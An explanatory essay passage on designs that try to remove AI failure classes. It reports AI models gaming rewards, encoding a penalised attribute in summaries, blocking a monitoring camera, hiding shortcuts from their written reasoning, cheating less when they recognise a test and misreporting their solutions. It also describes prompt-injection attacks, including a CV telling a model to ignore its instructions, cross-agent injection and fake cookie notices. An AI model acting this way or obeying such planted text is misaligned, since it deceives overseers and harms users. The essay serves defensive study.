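Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help to write proofs, but expected it to be little help with models and specifications until it was far beyond human level, which would be too late. His first prediction has held up well, as the proofs for 123 software libraries showed. The evidence so far mostly supports the second too, since AI-written specifications have often been wrong. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

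He also asked how anyone would know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesizer but can't easily confirm that the wiring matches the description. A user of a chatbot on a distant server can't even inspect the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Ammann lists the problem among those that still need research.

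Hatfield-Dodds thinks that developers who used only verified systems in place of general-purpose AI would be unable to compete. The history of memory safety partly supports this, since most systems programmers stayed with C until a safe language was about as fast. A gatekeeper that blocks everything it can't verify would be a much greater handicap than losing a few per cent of speed, because it would rule out most of what people now use chatbots for. Tegmark proposes a law against powerful AI without quantitative safety limits, modelled on the rules for new medicines. Such a law would remove the competitive disadvantage within a country, but competitors elsewhere could ignore it.

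Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work has to be done only once. After someone has built a good specification and a verifier, checking each new AI system takes little effort, whereas testers must start again with every model. Rust's compiler and Google's `SafeHtml` libraries save effort in the same way. But the savings depend on a specification that many systems can share, which brings back the problem of defining harm.

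Even some of the sceptics would keep the part of the plan that concerns software. A container for an AI agent, for example, could come with a proof that the agent can't read certain files or connect to an unapproved address. The rule is exact, a machine can check it, and it holds whether or not the agent is aligned. But it doesn't limit how the agent uses the access it has, so an agent allowed to send email can still send fraudulent email.

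## Failure classes that designers have tried to remove from AI systems

In prompt injection, an AI system wrongly treats text in its data as an instruction. For example, if an agent can read and send a user's email, anyone who knows the user's address can send instructions for the agent, such as an order to forward the user's messages, and the agent may follow them. This is the AI failure most like the flaws that better languages and libraries have removed from ordinary software, and researchers now have a design that removes part of it. Attempts to remove failures that come from a model's own training, such as cheating on tasks, have been less successful.

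### Why SQL injection has a clean fix

In December 2025 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, described a recruiter who asks a language model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, which looks like the same mistake. Here are two ways for a program to find a candidate in a database:

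```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM cvs WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM cvs WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

If someone enters the name `' OR '1'='1`, the first line returns every CV, because the opening quotation mark ends the name and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The second line sends the command and the name separately. The database replaces the question mark with the name only after it has parsed the command, so no name can change the command.

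A language model has no equivalent of the question mark that keeps data separate from commands in a database query. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach it as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text), and it predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to prioritise the instruction, mark the CV as data or filter out suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but attackers can keep rephrasing their orders. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks would be a failure in security, because attackers look for the other 1 per cent.

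David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confusable deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks. David C advises assuming that the model will be tricked and using ordinary code to limit the damage. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

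### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presented one of the first detailed designs of this kind, CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Christoph Kern, who had developed Google's Safe Coding, co-wrote the paper.

Suppose that a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL gives this request to a privileged model, which sees nothing else and writes a short program. In a simplified version of Willison's example, the program looks like this:

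```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, but it cannot call any tools. If the email contains an instruction to forward all the user's messages, the quarantined model may well be fooled, but the program has no line that forwards messages and the model can't add one.

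The model that reads the email could still return the attacker's address as Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the two-model design, which Willison had proposed in 2023, and fixed it with an interpreter that runs the program and records where each value came from. In the example, `address` came from an email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. A security policy can then allow `send_email` only if the recipient is a known contact, and otherwise make the assistant ask the user first.

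CaMeL does not contradict David C, who recommends the paper. The model is still as easy to confuse, but the interpreter is ordinary code that keeps the program and the data apart, much as a database does when a query uses a question mark as a placeholder for data.

### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a set of 97 everyday tasks, in areas such as email, banking and travel, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for one with no defence.

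A later test found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The SecureClaw team had little reason to tune a competitor's software, and it had to adapt CaMeL's published code to its own test setup. The setup matters because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the format. AgentDojo doesn't supply these descriptions, so Debenedetti and colleagues had to add them. The loss of usefulness therefore depends on the model and on how well the tools are documented, and a single percentage is a poor measure of it.

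*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If this drop keeps shrinking as models improve, developers will have less reason to avoid the design.

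### An attack between two protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents that are safe individually are also safe together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without security policies. A coordinator received the request to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, a messaging service. It got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent, roughly like this:

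```python
notify("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The team had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the notification agent treated the coordinator's whole message, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so its privileged model wrote a program that sent the email.

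The team also proved that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one such agent and at least one tool returns untrusted data, that data can change the plan for at least one request. The proof assumes only that users can ask the agents to combine their tools in ordinary ways.

The repair follows the same idea as the question mark in the SQL command:

```python
notify("Send the attached summary to Julie on Slack",
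       {"summary": summary})
```

The interpreter does not run the line if any part of the first argument came from a tool. The notification agent's privileged model receives only the instruction, and the summary is passed separately with a record of its origin.

To test the repair, the team divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and attempted 949 attacks on each model in each version. The table gives the share that succeeded.

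| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All of the attacks that got past CaMeL in the middle column, about nine out of 4,745, used the gap between agents.

The last row does not show that better training has made CaMeL unnecessary, because a result of 0 in 949 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 250, and an attacker can send thousands of emails. The attacks in the benchmark were also fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large exercise, testers who adapted their attacks to the target broke through every leading model they tried. Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies to the zero for GPT-5.5 on its own,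 but the zeros in the right-hand column are also supported by an argument that covers attacks nobody has tried.

### Fake cookie notices

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model receives no input from the screen, so the program it writes has to cover whatever might appear there. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and roughly half of the 41 were in fallback branches that never ran.

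An attacker still can't add an action to the plan, but may be able to choose among the actions already in it, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a sensible plan for browsing the web includes a step that closes any cookie notice. They made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. A security policy is little help because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. A call to `send_email` always sends an email, but a click at a certain point may close a window or delete a file.

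The team tried two extra checks. One compared the picture on the screen with the page's underlying code, which stopped the attack in simple banner advertisements but not in another common type. The other used a second model as a cross-check, but small changes to an advertisement's pixels fooled that model too.

The isolation also greatly reduced performance. Foerster and colleagues report that it kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28 per cent.

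### Limits on adoption

Even where policies work, somebody has to write and update them. The policies also have to send doubtful cases to the user, and Willison worries that people who must constantly approve actions will begin to approve everything. Some requests don't fit the design at all. If a user says "do whatever my boss asks in this email", the instructions are in the email, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read, so it cannot plan the steps. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this limit. Their designs gain security by preventing an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

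Research on CaMeL continued through 2026. *CaMeLoT* (2026), for instance, adds a way to verify a plan before it runs. But the published results come from benchmarks, and no widely used assistant is publicly known to run on CaMeL. Programmers lost little by using Google's strict templates, which removed most cross-site scripting from large applications within a few years, but an assistant that fails at a fifth more of its tasks is much harder to sell.

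### MONA and rewards that come later

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to maximize a score, called the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write in *MONA* that developers mostly deal with this by "patching", or noticing a bad behaviour and changing the reward so that the behaviour no longer earns a high reward. Patching can't remove reward hacking that developers fail to notice.

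MONA, from Google DeepMind, is meant to prevent tricks that need more than one step. Suppose a model must write tests for a program that recognizes prime numbers, and then write the program. It earns one reward if the tests are correct and another if the program passes them. The model could test only 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are all prime, and then write a program that always answers yes. It would earn both rewards even though the program is useless.

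Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits the first step with the rewards of later ones. MONA leaves the later rewards out. At each step $t$ the model is trained to maximize

$$r_t + a_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $a_t$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer may be a person or another model. With invented numbers, the choice of tests looks like this:

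| | Varied tests | Only 2, 3, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Total in ordinary training** | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Overseer's rating of the tests | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Total for the first step in MONA** | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The overseer doesn't have to recognize the trick. If both sets of tests got the same rating, the model would still have no reason to prefer the set that makes the next step easy. But the rating must not depend on what happens later. If the overseer waited to see how well the program scored, the model would again be rewarded for the easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues found in one experiment that multi-step tricks could return in this way.

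The MONA paper tests its training method in three small settings. The first was a coding task with the model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training led to high measured rewards but poor programs, as judged by separate tests that the model never saw. Training with MONA led to lower measured rewards but better programs.

In the second experiment, the same model rewrote loan applications as summaries and then decided on them. An applicant's nationality helped predict the right score, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the wording of its summary. In the third experiment, a camera monitored a simple simulated agent that earned points for moving a block. Ordinary training taught the agent to obstruct the camera's view and score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors.

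Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA a model has no incentive to influence rewards after the current step. The proof covers only what training encourages, so a model may still cheat because of habits it acquired elsewhere. The model also has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer, so MONA does nothing to prevent flattery, which needs only one step. The two experiments with language models had just two steps each, while a modern agent may take hundreds, and each would need a rating.

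MONA could also make a model less capable. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have given it a low rating. The team therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited harm. Models have become far more capable since then, so that advice may need reconsidering.

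### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Penalizing those signs can make them rarer in the reasoning without reducing the cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common in the actual solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent over the run.

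These figures allow a rough estimate of what happened to the shortcuts themselves, if we assume that there were 100 at the start and that their number grew in line with the suspicious features.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| **All shortcuts** | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of hidden shortcuts quadrupled, while the number visible in the reasoning fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model revealed its shortcuts there about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty led the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. It is only one small run, but the result agrees with MONA's loan experiment, where a penalty for naming a nationality trained the model to hide it.

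*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts that OpenAI had published a warning against such training around the time it released its model o3. A software team that stopped its sanitizers from reporting errors would similarly get fewer reports but have just as many flaws.

### Newer models cheat less, at least in tests

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks.

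peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found much the same in a set of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But in one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line had hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also gave false accounts of some of its solutions, and it exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming test that nobody had designed as a trap.

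peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If it holds up, a low rate of cheating in tests may partly mean that the model has recognized the test.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons, after its main training. This offers little protection once they publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone can then train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested removing the relevant text before training so that the model never learns it.

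The researchers removed material related to biological threats from a large collection of text and trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the rest. They then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards had seldom survived more than a few dozen steps of this training. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

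That is a big improvement, though the attack was cheaper than it sounds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so this attack needed about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A single high-end AI chip can do that in roughly nine hours. Computing power would hardly stop a determined group, so the protection comes mostly from the difficulty of collecting the text.

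The main exception is that the filtered models could still use dangerous material if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. A much larger model might also infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and tests on models of this size can't show whether it would. Filtering is most useful for models with published weights, since their developers can't patch them after release. A model that can search the web also needs other safeguards.

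### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to remove a much larger class of failure. They argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that current training methods may produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to study the world and the safety of other AI systems.

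The Scientist AI could also guard an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent tries to delete some old backups. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this causes serious harm, and a simple program would block the deletion if the estimate was above a set limit. The Scientist AI would have nothing to gain from letting a harmful action through, though a second agent in the same role might.

Like guaranteed safe AI, the proposal depends on someone defining harm. There is also no exact test for whether a trained network has goals, so it would be hard to confirm that a finished Scientist AI had none. And even if its designers leave goals out, they can't stop a user from turning a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would be most likely to make money and having a program carry out each answer.

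In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. It does not seem to have published a complete Scientist AI, or a test in which one guards a capable agent, so there are no results to compare with those for CaMeL or MONA.

### The attempts against the five conditions

The five conditions that helped to remove memory errors also help to explain why these attempts have got such different results.

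| Condition | CaMeL | MONA | Data filtering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same definition for every purpose | Yes for added actions, no for misuse of data | Yes, once designers decide what a step is | No, each subject needs its own | No exact definition of a goal |
| Mechanical, local check | Yes, with the repair between agents | No check on the finished model | A filter that can make mistakes | None yet |
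| Few, marked exceptions | Policies and approvals, which may be many | Not marked | Not marked | Unknown |
| New work can adopt it first | Yes | Yes | Yes, but released models stay as they are | Yes, if built |
| Countable outcome | Yes, in tests | Only where testers can see the trick | Partly, by testing knowledge | Not yet |

Of the designs in this section, only CaMeL removes a class of failure in the way Rust does. It prevents untrusted text from adding an action to an agent's plan, however an attacker words it, provided that the interpreter is correct. Attackers can still supply false data or influence which of the planned actions the agent takes, and security policies make this harder only if they are well written.

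MONA removes an incentive for multi-step cheating, which should make it rarer but doesn't rule it out. Filtering training data also makes a failure rarer because the model knows less about a dangerous subject, but the model can still learn about it from a prompt. A Scientist AI would remove a whole class of failures if it worked as intended. The accidental penalty in Google's training run removed no class of failures and made the remaining shortcuts harder to count.

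CaMeL and data filtering are security measures against people who want to misuse a model, while MONA and Scientist AI concern what the model itself pursues, which is closer to what alignment researchers worry about. CaMeL, the attempt that best meets the conditions, therefore doesn't address alignment directly. Its trusted base includes the privileged model, and if that model were misaligned, it could write a plan that harms the user, and the interpreter would run it wherever the policies allowed.

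CaMeL may still help against such a model. Foerster and colleagues point out that the full plan exists before the agent acts, so a person or a program can read it and reject it. A plan of five tool calls is easy to read, but one with 41 tool calls and about as many branches is much harder, and a reviewer would still have to recognize a harmful plan that looked reasonable.
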